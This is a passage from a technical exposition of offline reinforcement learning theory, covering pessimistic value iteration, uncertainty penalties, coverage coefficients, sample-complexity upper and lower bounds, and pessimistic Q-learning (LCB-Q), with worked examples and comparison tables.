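Haußmann and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve the exponents for continuous actions under these assumptions alone. In the deterministic case, this result applies to learners whose starting states are spread out, as when a simulator restarts at random. If the error's slope also changes gradually, the rate for one action dimension improves to N^(−2/5). Like their regression bound, the rates in the table assume a fresh batch of data in every round.

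Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, work with a single fixed dataset in which each action is an entire curve, such as the torque on a joint over one decision interval. These actions are harder to handle because curves have no ordinary probability density, and the smooth curves that a learned policy chooses may all lie some distance from every curve in the data.

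Their coverage condition concerns only the errors the chosen regression method can produce. If such an error has root-mean-square size x on the data, its size at the actions the policies choose must be at most a constant times x^ϑ, for some ϑ between 0 and 1. The classical condition corresponds to ϑ = 1. In a two-state example, every action the policies can choose is some distance from the data, and no finite coefficient exists, but the condition holds with ϑ = 8/9. The Q-function in this example is linear in the action, so data on some curves give information about others.

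The states need a separate condition. One transition may enlarge the root-mean-square error by at most a factor C_B, and the main theorem requires γC_B < 1. This means a C_B below 1.11 at γ = 0.9 and below 1.01 at γ = 0.99. The random-policy corridor does not satisfy it at γ = 0.9 if an error can occur at one position alone, because moving forward halves the amount of data and C_B is then at least √2. Where the condition holds, the loss relative to the best policy in a fixed smooth class is at most a constant times

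(γC_B)^M + ε_Q + ε_π

after M rounds, where ε_Q is the error in fitting the Q-function and ε_π the error in choosing the policy. With N trajectories of T steps, the loss in the two-state example falls as (NT)^(−2/9), apart from logarithmic factors. Under further conditions, a simple neural network achieves (NT)^(−1/6) with finitely many states and (NT)^(−1/14) with continuous ones. At the last of these rates, halving the loss takes about 16,000 times as much data.

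Lin and colleagues also trained policies to control a simulated pendulum, using 20 datasets at each of five sizes from 2,000 to 32,000 transitions. The learned torque curves were further from the logged ones than the behaviour policy's curves were. To see whether this distance mattered, they took the difference between the last two fitted Q-functions and divided its mean square at the learned actions by its mean square on the data. With a neural network, this ratio stayed near 1 at every dataset size. With kernel ridge regression, the learned actions were again further from the data, but the ratio rose as the datasets grew.

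## Uncertainty penalties in value iteration

The guarantee for fitted Q-iteration depends on a coverage coefficient that accounts for every policy the method might produce. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each update can make the guarantee depend on the single-policy coefficient C⋆ instead, because overestimates do more harm than underestimates.

### Why overestimates do more harm

The theorem by Buckman and colleagues on predicted values V̂(π) allows any policy π to stand in for π⋆. In full, the loss of the policy π̂ with the highest prediction satisfies

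If π̂ is the policy that maximizes the estimated value V̂, and π⋆ is the policy that maximizes the true value V, then V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ min over π of { [V(π⋆) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)] } + max over π of [V̂(π) − V(π)]. The first term is small when some near-optimal policy is not underestimated by much, and the second is the largest overestimate of any policy's value. An uncertainty penalty lowers V̂, which reduces the second term but can increase the first.

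Underestimation therefore does harm only if it affects every good policy, whereas overestimating a single bad policy can lead the algorithm to choose it. No smaller bound holds in general.

To connect this with data, let u(s,a) be a limit on the error of one dataset update at (s,a) that holds with high probability for all pairs at once. Let U(π) be the discounted sum of u over the pairs that π visits in the estimated environment. An unpenalised prediction is then within U(π) of the truth, and the theorem becomes

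loss ≤ min over π of { V(π⋆) − V(π) + U(π) } + max over π of U(π).

Now subtract α·u(s,a) from every update, where the pessimism weight α is between 0 and 1. This lowers each prediction by α·U(π). A prediction can then be too low by at most (1+α)·U(π) and too high by at most (1−α)·U(π), which gives

loss ≤ min over π of { V(π⋆) − V(π) + (1+α)·U(π) } + (1−α) · max over π of U(π).

At α = 1 the maximum drops out of the bound. In the one-state example with u = 1/√n, where n is the number of samples of an action, U is 1 for always playing a and 10 for always playing b. The bound is then 11 − 9α, which falls from 11 with no penalty (α = 0) to 2 with the full penalty (α = 1).

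Raising α never makes this bound worse, because U(π) for the comparison policy cannot exceed the largest U. Buckman and colleagues nevertheless say that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1. Both can be true because u is a worst-case limit and actual errors are usually smaller. A fraction of the penalty may then be enough to stop the harmful overestimates, and anything more only lowers the estimates of good policies.

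The unpenalised bound is a worst case, but Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks come close to it. Some poorly covered policies will have inflated predictions, and since bad policies greatly outnumber good ones, the policy with the highest prediction will probably be bad. This is an argument from plausibility, and how well it applies depends on how varied the data are.

### Penalising distance from the behaviour policy

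Many methods for neural networks penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour policy and do not estimate uncertainty at all. Buckman and colleagues call these methods proximal and count conservative Q-learning among them. The version they analyse subtracts

α·TV(s)/(1−γ)²

from the value of each state, where TV(s) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in s.

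This penalty follows from the uncertainty penalty if u takes its largest sensible value, 1/(1−γ), at every pair. It therefore treats an action with a million samples like an action with one. The penalty doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so the method may not approach the optimal policy even with unlimited data. Once α reaches 1−γ, the method copies the behaviour policy. In the one-state example, this means playing b once in 101 steps and losing only about 0.01, but the loss would be much larger if the behaviour policy were poor.

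Buckman and colleagues conclude that a tighter estimate of u can always improve on a proximal penalty. They also noted in 2020 that nobody knew how to compute a valid u for a neural network. Updating a network for one state-action pair changes its values at others, so the number of samples of a pair no longer determines the error there. Disagreement among several networks roughly indicates uncertainty but gives no guaranteed limit on the error.

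### Tests on a grid and on small video games

Buckman and colleagues compared four methods on an 8-by-8 grid with γ = 0.99: imitation of the behaviour policy, unpenalised planning, planning with an uncertainty penalty, and planning with a proximal penalty. At each step, the agent chose one of four moves, but 20% of the time it went in a random direction. Each reward was 0 or 1, with a mean drawn separately for every state and action.

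One experiment used 2,000 transitions and varied the behaviour policy from random to optimal. Another varied the dataset size from 1 to 200,000 transitions, collected by a policy that acted optimally half the time and randomly otherwise. The results, averaged over 1,000 trials, followed the pattern the bounds predict. Unpenalised planning did badly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy, because many actions had no samples. Imitation did as well as the policy it copied. The proximal method improved on imitation but remained suboptimal as the data grew. The uncertainty penalty gave the best results overall.

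The penalty in this test was much weaker than the one in the theorem. The experimenters folded all its constants into α and chose α = 1 by a manual search, which makes the penalty about 1/√n, where n is the count for the state-action pair. For this grid, the constant from Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence is about 215. With 2,000 transitions spread evenly over the 256 state-action pairs, the theoretical penalty would be about 76 per update, when the highest possible return is 100. The experiment therefore supports a penalty proportional to 1/√n, but not one as large as the proof requires. Buckman and colleagues also point out that an offline method cannot choose α this way, by trying policies in the environment.

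They then trained neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, using 500,000 transitions per dataset. The behaviour policy ranged from a trained, nearly optimal player to a random one. Unpenalised learning did well on the varied data and badly on the nearly optimal player's data, and imitation did the reverse. The pessimistic method imitated good players and improved somewhat on weaker ones. But in Freeway, it barely improved on imitation even where unpenalised learning was close to optimal.

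The experimenters could test only the proximal penalty this way because they lacked a valid u, and each result averages just three runs. They also struggled to keep optimisation error low. Each round of fitted Q-iteration needed about 250,000 gradient steps, and they had to reinitialise the network every round. With too little training per round, performance suffered and the values sometimes diverged.

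### Splitting the loss into three parts

The bound above compares whole policies, but *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* traces the loss to individual states and actions. The paper covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, but its argument carries over to discounted rewards.

Let Q̂ be any estimate, V̂(s) its highest value in state s, and π̂ its greedy policy. Define

ι(s,a) = (TQ̂)(s,a) − Q̂(s,a),

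which is the amount by which the estimate falls below its own exact update. For an estimate that has settled, ι is the per-iteration error with its sign reversed. A positive ι means that the estimate is too low for the values that follow it, and a negative ι means that it is too high.

Start by comparing V̂ with the true value of π̂. Both take the action π̂(s), so

V̂(s) − V^π̂(s) = −ι(s,π̂(s)) + γ·E[V̂(s′) − V^π̂(s′)].

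The same equation applies at s′ and every later state, so substituting it repeatedly gives minus the discounted sum of ι along the path of π̂.

Now compare V⋆ with V̂. Adding and subtracting Q̂(s,π⋆(s)) gives

V⋆(s) − V̂(s) = ι(s,π⋆(s)) + γ·E[V⋆(s′) − V̂(s′)] + Q̂(s,π⋆(s)) − Q̂(s,π̂(s)),

where s′ is the next state after π⋆(s). Repeated substitution gives sums along the path of π⋆. Adding the two comparisons,

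V⋆ − V^π̂ = −Σ γ^t·E_π̂[ι] + Σ γ^t·E_π⋆[ι] + Σ γ^t·E_π⋆[Q̂(s,π⋆(s)) − Q̂(s,π̂(s))],

where E_π is an average over the pairs that π reaches after t steps in the true environment.

This is an equality, and the unpenalised one-state example shows how its terms combine. In that example, Q̂(a) = 9.6 and Q̂(b) = 10, so ι is 0 for a and −0.5 for b. The learned policy always plays b, so the sum along its path contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5. The sum along the optimal path is 0, and the last term is (9.6 − 10) × 10 = −4. The total is 5 + 0 − 4 = 1, which is the actual loss.

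The last term, which the paper calls optimisation error, is never positive for a greedy policy. The paper calls the sum along the optimal path intrinsic uncertainty. The optimal policy does not depend on the data, so this sum is small if the data cover that path well. The sum along the learned path is harder to control, because the data determine both the errors and the policy. If the policy were independent of the errors, unbiased errors would average out. But a greedy policy tends to select actions whose values are overestimated, and the paper calls the resulting loss spurious correlation.

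### What a valid penalty guarantees

Pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI, subtracts a penalty b(s,a) from each dataset update and raises negative results to zero. Its discounted version is called VI-LCB, for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. Suppose the penalty is valid, meaning that at the final estimate

|(T̂Q̂)(s,a) − (TQ̂)(s,a)| ≤ b(s,a) for every pair (s,a).

Then 0 ≤ ι ≤ 2b at every pair. To see this, first take a pair where the penalised update is not negative. There Q̂ = T̂Q̂ − b, so

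ι = TQ̂ − T̂Q̂ + b.

The difference TQ̂ − T̂Q̂ lies between −b and b, so ι is between 0 and 2b. If the penalised update is negative, the method sets Q̂ to zero, and ι equals TQ̂. TQ̂ is nonnegative because rewards and estimates are nonnegative, and it is below 2b because TQ̂ ≤ T̂Q̂ + b and T̂Q̂ < b.

PEVI also caps each estimate at the largest return still possible. If the penalty is valid, the cap has no effect, because T̂Q̂ − b is at most TQ̂, which is already within the cap.

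Returning to the decomposition, the sum along the learned path now enters with a minus sign and contains no negative ι, so it cannot increase the loss. The optimisation term cannot increase it either. What remains is

V⋆ − V^π̂ ≤ 2·Σ γ^t·E_π⋆[b].

The loss is at most twice the discounted penalty along the optimal path, however uncertain the other actions are. The comparison of V̂ with V^π̂ also shows that V̂ ≤ V^π̂, so the method's predicted value is a guaranteed minimum for the value of the policy it returns. This helps a user who cannot test the policy before deploying it.

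The factor of 2 arises because sampling error can lower the estimated value of a good action by b, and the penalty lowers it by another b. A pessimistic method can then reject this action in favor of a worse one whose value is known precisely from the data.

### The one-state example with a penalty

Let the penalty in the one-state example be 1/√n. Action a has 100 samples and a penalty of 0.1, while b has one sample and a penalty of 1. The estimates settle where

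Q̂(a) = 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.9·V̂ and Q̂(b) = 1 − 1 + 0.9·V̂.

Action a has the higher value, so V̂ = 0.5 + 0.9·V̂, which gives V̂ = 5. Then Q̂(a) = 5 and Q̂(b) = 4.5. The greedy policy chooses a and has zero loss. The penalties are valid because the actual reward errors are 0 and 0.5. The bound on the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2. V̂ underestimates the optimal value of 6 by 1.

Without the penalty, the estimated value was 4 too high. The penalised estimate is closer to the true value, but the choice is right because the actions are ranked correctly. Changing the constant c in the penalty c/√n shows this more clearly.

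| c | Q̂(a) | Q̂(b) | Greedy policy | Loss | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.60 | 10.00 | always b | 1 | none, penalty invalid |
| 0.4 | 5.96 | 6.00 | always b | 1 | none, penalty invalid |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 5.45 | always a | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.50 | always a | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.70 | always a | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | tie | 0 or 1 | 12 |

At c = 0.4 the estimated state value is exactly right, but the policy is wrong. The policy becomes optimal at c ≈ 0.44, slightly before the penalty becomes valid at 0.5, so validity is sufficient but not necessary. The policy is still optimal at c = 3, although the estimated value is only half the true one. When c reaches 6, both estimates are zero and the data no longer affect the choice.

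Increasing c also weakens the guarantee while the actual loss stays at zero. A larger penalty is more likely to be valid, but the bound always includes the penalty along the optimal path.

### What the guarantee assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the penalty is valid for every state-action pair at once. Separate 95% confidence intervals are not enough, because with 1,000 pairs, about 50 intervals would not contain the value they estimate, and the greedy policy would favour the pairs whose estimates were too high. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence for all 1,000 pairs together if log(2/0.05) under the square root is replaced with log(2,000/0.05), which makes the penalty only about 1.7 times as large.

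The penalty must also cover the error at the estimate the method computes from the data. Arguments for reused samples, such as leave-one-out, handle the estimate's dependence on that data.

If the penalty is too small at some pair, the sum along the learned path returns. Let v(s,a) be the amount by which T̂Q̂ − TQ̂ exceeds b, or zero if it does not. Then ι is at least −v, and the bound on the loss gains the term

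Σ γ^t·E_π̂[v].

A shortfall of v at a state-action pair that the policy repeats at every step can thus lower the policy's value by up to v/(1−γ). In the example with c = 0.4, the penalty on b is too small by 0.1, so this term is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which equals the actual loss. The policy chooses b because of this shortfall. An equal shortfall would have no effect at an action that the policy still didn't choose.

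The proof requires the lower half of the validity condition, ι ≥ 0, wherever the learned policy might go, so the penalty must cover overestimates at every state-action pair. It requires the upper half, ι ≤ 2b, only along the optimal path, so underestimates elsewhere can exceed the penalty without weakening the bound.

Before the data arrive, whether a penalty is valid depends on the constant c. A single reward between 0 and 1 cannot be more than 1 from its mean, so the penalty of 1 on b is always valid. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the average of 100 samples of a is within 0.1 of 0.6 about 97% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance of the rewards and requires c ≈ 1.5 to guarantee 95% confidence for both actions.

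*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* also assumes that each reward and next state follow the environment's true probabilities, given the current state and action. The data collector may choose actions in any way, even by learning from earlier results. But the assumption fails if the outcome depends on something missing from the recorded state. More data then shrinks the penalty without removing the error.

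The bound is also useful only if the data cover a good policy. At an unseen pair the penalty has to be about 1/(1−γ), and if π⋆ visits such pairs often, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. The same proof works with any other policy π in place of π⋆ and gives

V^π − V^π̂ ≤ 2·Σ γ^t·E_π[b].

A pessimistic method therefore competes with every policy that the data cover well, even if the optimal policy is not among them. It can also outperform the behaviour policy by choosing the best of the well-covered actions.

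### Penalties for linear models

A table allows a separate penalty for every pair. For larger problems, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known vector of d features φ(s,a). PEVI then computes each update by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. At each step it uses the uncertainty penalty

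b(s,a) = β·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the data plus the identity matrix. The square root is small when the data contain many feature vectors in the direction of φ(s,a), so similar pairs can support one another even if they never occur together. With a separate feature for each pair, it reduces to 1/√(n+1).

For K trajectories of H steps, the proof sets β proportional to d·H, up to a logarithmic factor. A factor of √d in β comes from the paper's covering argument for reused data. Splitting the trajectories into H groups, one for each step, removes that factor but leaves only K/H trajectories per step, which increases the error by a factor of √H. When the data cover all features, splitting therefore improves the bound only if the task has fewer steps than features (H < d).

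### From penalty to sample size

The simplest case is a single decision with no future. The coverage coefficient is then C⋆ = 1/μ(a⋆), the inverse of the optimal action's share of the data. For rewards with normal noise of variance 1, Chen and colleagues use the penalty √(2·log(4A/δ)/n), where A is the number of actions. With probability 1−δ, the chosen action loses at most

4·√(C⋆·log(4A/δ)/N),

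provided that N is at least 8C⋆·log(2/δ).

This resolves the earlier example with mean rewards of 1 and 0 and a single sample of the bad action. At δ = 0.05, the penalty on the single sample is about 3.2. With 10,000 samples in all, the penalised average of the good action is about 0.97. The algorithm picks the bad action only if its one reward exceeds about 4.15, which happens in fewer than 2 of every 100,000 datasets.

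For repeated decisions, write the discounted sum along the optimal path as an average over d⋆(s), the discounted share of time that π⋆ spends in state s:

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) · Σ over s of d⋆(s)·b(s,π⋆(s)).

Take the Hoeffding-style penalty b = (1/(1−γ))·√(L/n), where L is a logarithmic term. A dataset of N independent transitions contains about N·μ(s,π⋆(s)) samples of the optimal action in s. By the definition of C⋆, this is at least N·d⋆(s)/C⋆. Substituting this count gives

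d⋆(s)·b(s,π⋆(s)) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · √(L·C⋆·d⋆(s)/N).

The shares d⋆(s) add up to one, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their square roots add up to at most √S, where S is the number of states. Therefore

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ)² · √(S·C⋆·L/N).

Halving the loss requires four times as many transitions. If the number of states or C⋆ doubles, reaching the same loss requires twice as many. The number of actions appears only in the logarithm, because the optimal policy needs just one action per state.

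Chen and colleagues separately handle states with too few expected samples for the actual count to be reliable. If N·μ(s,π⋆(s)) is at most a logarithmic threshold, the share of time the optimal policy spends in s is at most C⋆ times that threshold divided by N. Even with a full penalty of 1/(1−γ) at every such state, their total contribution is of order S·C⋆/((1−γ)N), which shrinks faster than the main term as N grows.

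### Hoeffding and Bernstein penalties

The Bernstein-style penalty described earlier replaces the full range of the next state's value with its estimated variance. Its main part is the larger of

√(L·Var(V̂)/n) and 2L/((1−γ)n).

For example, let γ = 0.99 and L = 10, and suppose the next state's value has a standard deviation of 1. The table leaves out the cap on the penalty and a small term of 5/N.

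| Samples of the pair | Hoeffding-style penalty | Bernstein-style penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.6 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.003 |

When the number of samples n is small, the Bernstein-style penalty gains little because the variance estimate is unreliable and the penalty's second term dominates. The penalty falls as 1/n at first, then more slowly, as 1/√n, as n grows.

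The variance at a single pair can still be as large as 1/(4(1−γ)²), so this penalty need not be much smaller at every pair. The improvement comes from the optimal path as a whole, where high variance cannot occur everywhere. To show this, write P⋆V̂ for the expected value of V̂ after one step of π⋆, and let ⟨f⟩ be the average of a function f over d⋆. Two facts about d⋆ are enough. It satisfies

γ·⟨P⋆f⟩ = ⟨f⟩ − (1−γ)·E_ρ[f],

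where ρ is the distribution of the starting state, because the share of time in a state comes either from starting there or from arriving there. And since ι ≤ 2b, the difference V̂ − γP⋆V̂ is never below −2b.

Applying the first fact to V̂² gives ⟨P⋆(V̂²)⟩ ≤ ⟨V̂²⟩/γ², and so

⟨Var(V̂)⟩ ≤ ⟨V̂² − (γP⋆V̂)²⟩/γ² = ⟨(V̂ − γP⋆V̂)·(V̂ + γP⋆V̂)⟩/γ².

Adding 2b to the first factor makes it non-negative and can only increase the product. The second factor is at most 2/(1−γ). The average of V̂ − γP⋆V̂ equals (1−γ)·E_ρ[V̂], which is at most 1. Hence

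⟨Var(V̂)⟩ ≤ (2 + 4⟨b⟩)/(γ²(1−γ)).

When the average penalty is small, the average variance grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically. At γ = 0.99, the average variance is at most about 204, while a single state-action pair can have a variance of 2,500.

Using this bound with the counts and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as before, makes the average penalty of order √(S·C⋆·L/((1−γ)N)). The average penalty appears on both sides of the inequality, but its contribution on the right is small enough to absorb once N is sufficiently large. Multiplying by 2/(1−γ) gives a loss of order

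√(S·C⋆·L/((1−γ)³N)).

To bring the loss below ε, the number of transitions therefore has to grow as

S·C⋆/((1−γ)³ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors. This is the result that Li and co-authors proved in the work they published in final form in 2024. It holds for every ε up to the largest possible loss, and the method does not need to know C⋆.

The corresponding calculation with a Hoeffding-style penalty gives the fourth power of the horizon. The 2021 guarantee by Rashidinejad and co-authors has the fifth power because their algorithm divides the data among roughly 1/(1−γ) rounds, which adds another factor of the horizon.

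| Penalty | Use of the data | Growth with the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding-style | fresh samples each round | 1/(1−γ)⁵ |
| Hoeffding-style | all samples every round | 1/(1−γ)⁴ |
| Bernstein-style | all samples every round | 1/(1−γ)³ |

Each row needs a tenth as many samples as the one above it at γ = 0.9, and a hundredth as many at γ = 0.99. These figures describe growth rates and leave out constant factors. The constants in the sharpest proof are so large that, with 100 states, C⋆ = 2 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss below 1 would take more than 100 billion transitions.

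As an alternative to Bernstein's inequality, Buckman and colleagues tighten the penalty by applying Hoeffding's inequality to a whole state at once. This works because errors in different actions partly cancel. If two actions have two samples each, the penalty for choosing either one is proportional to √(1/2), or 0.71, while the penalty for an even mixture is proportional to 0.5. A pessimistic method with this penalty may therefore prefer a stochastic policy, so it can no longer improve the policy simply by taking the highest-valued action.

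### The lower bound

In general, no method can reduce the number of samples needed below the third power of the horizon. Chen and colleagues prove that if N is below a small constant times S·C⋆/((1−γ)³ε²), every algorithm has some problem on which, with probability at least 1/4, it returns a policy whose value is more than ε below optimal. The result requires γ ≥ 2/3, more than 12 states, C⋆ > 2 and a sufficiently small ε.

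The construction has S−1 states with a reward of 1 per step and one state with a reward of at most 4/7. In each state with reward 1, one of two actions keeps the agent there with probability slightly above γ, and the other with probability slightly below γ. An agent that leaves usually lands in the lower-reward state. The better action varies from state to state, so samples from one state don't help identify the better action in another.

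The required number of samples follows from a comparison of two coins. Changing the probability of staying by some amount changes the value by about that amount divided by (1−γ)². A difference of order ε in value thus corresponds to a difference of order (1−γ)²ε in probability. The outcome of staying or leaving has a variance of about 1−γ. Telling two coins apart takes a number of flips proportional to the variance divided by the squared difference, which is

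(1−γ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) = 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

The behaviour policy spends about 1/C⋆ of its time in the rewarding states, spread evenly over S−1 of them. Each state therefore receives about N/(S·C⋆) samples, and setting this equal to the required number gives the lower bound. This bound matches the guarantee for VI-LCB up to constant and logarithmic factors.

For linear models, the upper and lower bounds match less closely. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* proves that, for any algorithm, there is a linear problem and dataset for which the expected ratio of the loss to Σ E_π⋆[√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)] is at least a constant. PEVI's upper bound on the loss is 2β times the same sum, which leaves a gap of order d·H. Even so, the only uncertainty in either bound is the uncertainty along the optimal path, which no method can avoid.

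In the tabular case, C⋆ can also overstate the difficulty. Suppose the data cover all S·A pairs equally, but the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state. Then C⋆ is close to S·A, and the guarantee requires a sample size that grows with S²·A, although growth with S·A is enough for such data. Li and co-authors correct this by clipping d⋆(s,a) at 1/S. The clipped coefficient in this example is A, so the required sample size grows only with S·A. If the data come mostly from an expert, the coefficient stays near 1 and the required sample size grows only with S.

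## Pessimism in sample-by-sample Q-learning

VI-LCB reaches the optimal tabular rate by first estimating every transition probability and then planning with the estimates. Q-learning in its original form builds no such model. It reads one transition (s, a, r, s′) at a time and mixes a new target into the old estimate:

Q(s,a) ← (1−η)·Q(s,a) + η·(r + γ·max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)).

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it doesn't estimate the transitions as model-based methods do. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it stores 10,000 values, while a full transition table has 10 million entries. This memory saving matters less offline, where the dataset has to be stored anyway.

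In each round, value iteration combines all the samples of a state-action pair with the current values of the next states. Q-learning uses each sample only once, with the value estimate it has at that moment, so old targets contain outdated values. The learning rate has to reduce the weight of these targets, but this also discards some of the information in the old samples.

### The LCB-Q algorithm

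Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added an uncertainty penalty to this update and called the result LCB-Q. Their tasks have H steps and no discounting, and each step has its own rewards and transition probabilities. The dataset holds K episodes, so it has N = KH transitions. All values start at zero. LCB-Q goes through the episodes once, and at each step h it does the following:

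1. Add one to n, the number of times that (s,a) has occurred at step h.
2. Set the learning rate to ηₙ = (H+1)/(H+n) and the penalty to bₙ = c·√(H³L²/n), where c is a constant and L = log(SAN/δ).
3. Replace Qₕ(s,a) with (1−ηₙ)·Qₕ(s,a) + ηₙ·(r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) − bₙ).
4. Raise Vₕ(s) to the highest Qₕ(s,a′) if that is larger, and otherwise leave it alone.
5. If Vₕ(s) now equals the highest Qₕ(s,a′), record that action as the policy's choice in s at step h.

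An unlucky sample can lower Qₕ, but Vₕ never falls, because it keeps the highest estimate so far. If every estimate is a valid lower bound on the true value, the highest one is the closest to the true value. The policy keeps the action that produced that estimate.

### How much weight old targets keep

The first learning rate is 1, so the initial zero disappears at the first visit. Substituting the update into itself gives the estimate after n visits as a weighted average of past targets:

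Qₕ(s,a) = Σ from i=1 to n of wᵢ·(r + Vⁱ(s′ᵢ) − bᵢ), with wᵢ = ηᵢ·(1−ηᵢ₊₁)⋯(1−ηₙ).

Here s′ᵢ is the next state at the i-th visit and Vⁱ is the estimate of Vₕ₊₁ at that time. The weights add up to one. For H = 10 and n = 100, the last ten targets get about two-thirds of the weight, compared with a tenth in a plain average (η = 1/n).

The one-state example shows why recent targets need more weight. If the update is discounted and has no penalty, H = 10 in the learning rate, and every sample of a has a reward of exactly 0.6, then each update multiplies the distance between Q(a) and its true value of 6 by 1 − 0.1η. After 100 samples, the estimate is 5.57 with the LCB-Q learning rate. With a plain average it is only 2.46, and it would take about 150 billion samples to get as close to 6.

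Unlike value iteration, sample-by-sample Q-learning also depends on the order of the data. If the single sample of b comes last, the estimate of Q(b) is 1 + 0.9 × 5.57 = 6.02, and the greedy policy wrongly plays b. If it comes first, the estimate is 1 and the policy plays a. With a penalty of 1/√n, the policy plays a in both cases. Q(a) then ends at about 3.9, compared with 5 for penalised value iteration, because a single pass over the data does not reach the fixed point.

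Giving recent targets more weight makes the estimate noisier. If the noise in each target has the same variance, the variance of the weighted average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 1/n for a plain average and can be as large as 2H/n for LCB-Q. With H = 10, LCB-Q's estimate from 100 samples is about as noisy as a plain average of 18 samples. A constant learning rate would reduce the weight on old values even faster, but the noise in the estimate would never shrink to zero.

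### How errors pass from one step to the next

For a pair that has occurred at least once, subtracting the weighted average from Q⋆ₕ leaves three sums:

Q⋆ₕ − Qₕ = Σ wᵢ·P(V⋆ₕ₊₁ − Vⁱ) + Σ wᵢ·(PVⁱ − Vⁱ(s′ᵢ)) + Σ wᵢ·bᵢ,

where P averages over the true distribution of the next state. The first sum carries forward old value errors from the next step, the second is sampling noise, and the third is the accumulated penalty.

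Sampling noise is easier to handle here than in value iteration with reused data. LCB-Q computes Vⁱ from earlier episodes, before it reads the next state s′ᵢ, so s′ᵢ is a fresh draw. Each noise term therefore has mean zero given the earlier data, and martingale concentration inequalities apply without a leave-one-out argument. A second pass over the data would break this property.

Each noise term is at most H in absolute value and the squared weights add up to at most 2H/n, so the noise is of order √(H²·H/n) = √(H³/n), ignoring logarithms, which is why the penalty contains H³. The weighted average of the penalties lies between bₙ and 2bₙ, so it is at least as large as the noise when c is large enough.

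Shi and colleagues bound the inherited error by summing it over all episodes. A value error that enters one target stays in the estimate at every later visit, with a shrinking weight. With the LCB-Q learning rate, these weights sum to at most 1 + 1/H, however many visits follow. An error can therefore grow by at most this factor at each step and by at most (1+1/H)^H over H steps, which is below e ≈ 2.72.

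With a plain average, the first target has weight 1 after the first visit, 1/2 after the second, 1/3 after the third, and so on. Over 1,000 visits, these weights add up to about 7.5, so by the same argument, an error could grow by a factor of more than 500 million over ten steps.

### The lower bound on the policy's value

The central lemma states that, with high probability, every value estimate satisfies

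Vₕ(s) ≤ V^πₕ(s) ≤ V⋆ₕ(s)

throughout the run, where π is the policy recorded so far. The second inequality holds for any policy. The proof of the first works backwards from the end of the task, where all values are zero.

Suppose that the inequality holds at step h+1, and let a be the recorded action in s. Replace Q⋆ₕ and V⋆ₕ₊₁ in the decomposition with the values of π. The noise and penalty together are not negative, because the penalty covers the noise. The inherited sum is not negative either, since

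V^πₕ₊₁ ≥ Vₕ₊₁ ≥ Vⁱ.

The first inequality is the assumption about step h+1, and the second holds because the value estimates never fall. Therefore Qₕ(s,a) ≤ Q^πₕ(s,a). If Vₕ(s) last rose in an earlier episode, the same argument applies to the estimate from that episode, because the policy still uses the action recorded then. Without the rule in step 4, an old target could contain a value above the current estimate, and the induction would fail.

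As in value iteration, a valid penalty removes the term that depends on the learned policy. The loss is at most the gap between V⋆₁ and the final V₁. Since V₁ only rises, this gap is no larger than its average over the K episodes. Let Dₕ be the sum over episodes of the average gap V⋆ₕ − Vₕ at the states π⋆ visits at step h. Applying the decomposition to the optimal action gives

Dₕ ≤ (1+1/H)·Dₕ₊₁ + 2·(penalties on the optimal path at step h) + smaller terms.

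The smaller terms cover pairs not yet seen and random differences between the data and their expected frequencies. By the same counting argument as for value iteration, the average penalty on the optimal path at one step is of order √(H³SC⋆/k) after k episodes. Over all episodes, these penalties add up to order √(H³SC⋆K). Summing over H steps and dividing by K gives a loss of order

√(H⁵SC⋆/K) = √(H⁶SC⋆/N),

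so a loss of ε requires about H⁶SC⋆/ε² transitions, apart from logarithmic factors. Averaging over all episodes, including the poor early ones, costs only a constant factor, because the sum of 1/√k up to K is at most 2√K.

### Discounted rewards and a single trajectory

*The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* analyses the discounted version on data from one long trajectory, whose successive transitions are dependent. It proves that about SC⋆/((1−γ)⁵ε²) transitions are enough when ε is small. The dependence enters the error bound through the mixing time, roughly the number of steps the behaviour policy takes before its starting state no longer affects its current state. The mixing time appears only in terms that shrink as 1/N, while the main term shrinks as 1/√N, so it has little effect when the dataset is large.

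For Q-learning without a penalty, the best earlier guarantee required about 1/(μ_min·(1−γ)⁴ε²) transitions, where μ_min is the share of the data from the rarest state-action pair. This bound is infinite if any pair is missing from the data. Pessimism replaces 1/μ_min with SC⋆ but multiplies the bound by another 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the pessimistic bound is smaller only if 1/μ_min is more than about 100 times SC⋆, ignoring constants and logarithms.

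Chen and colleagues give a shorter proof for independent samples and report that a Bernstein-style penalty removes one horizon factor for small ε. The table compares the growth in sample size with that of value iteration that reuses all the data.

| Method | Value iteration | LCB-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding-style penalty | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 1/(1−γ)⁵ |
| Bernstein-style penalty | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1/(1−γ)⁴ |
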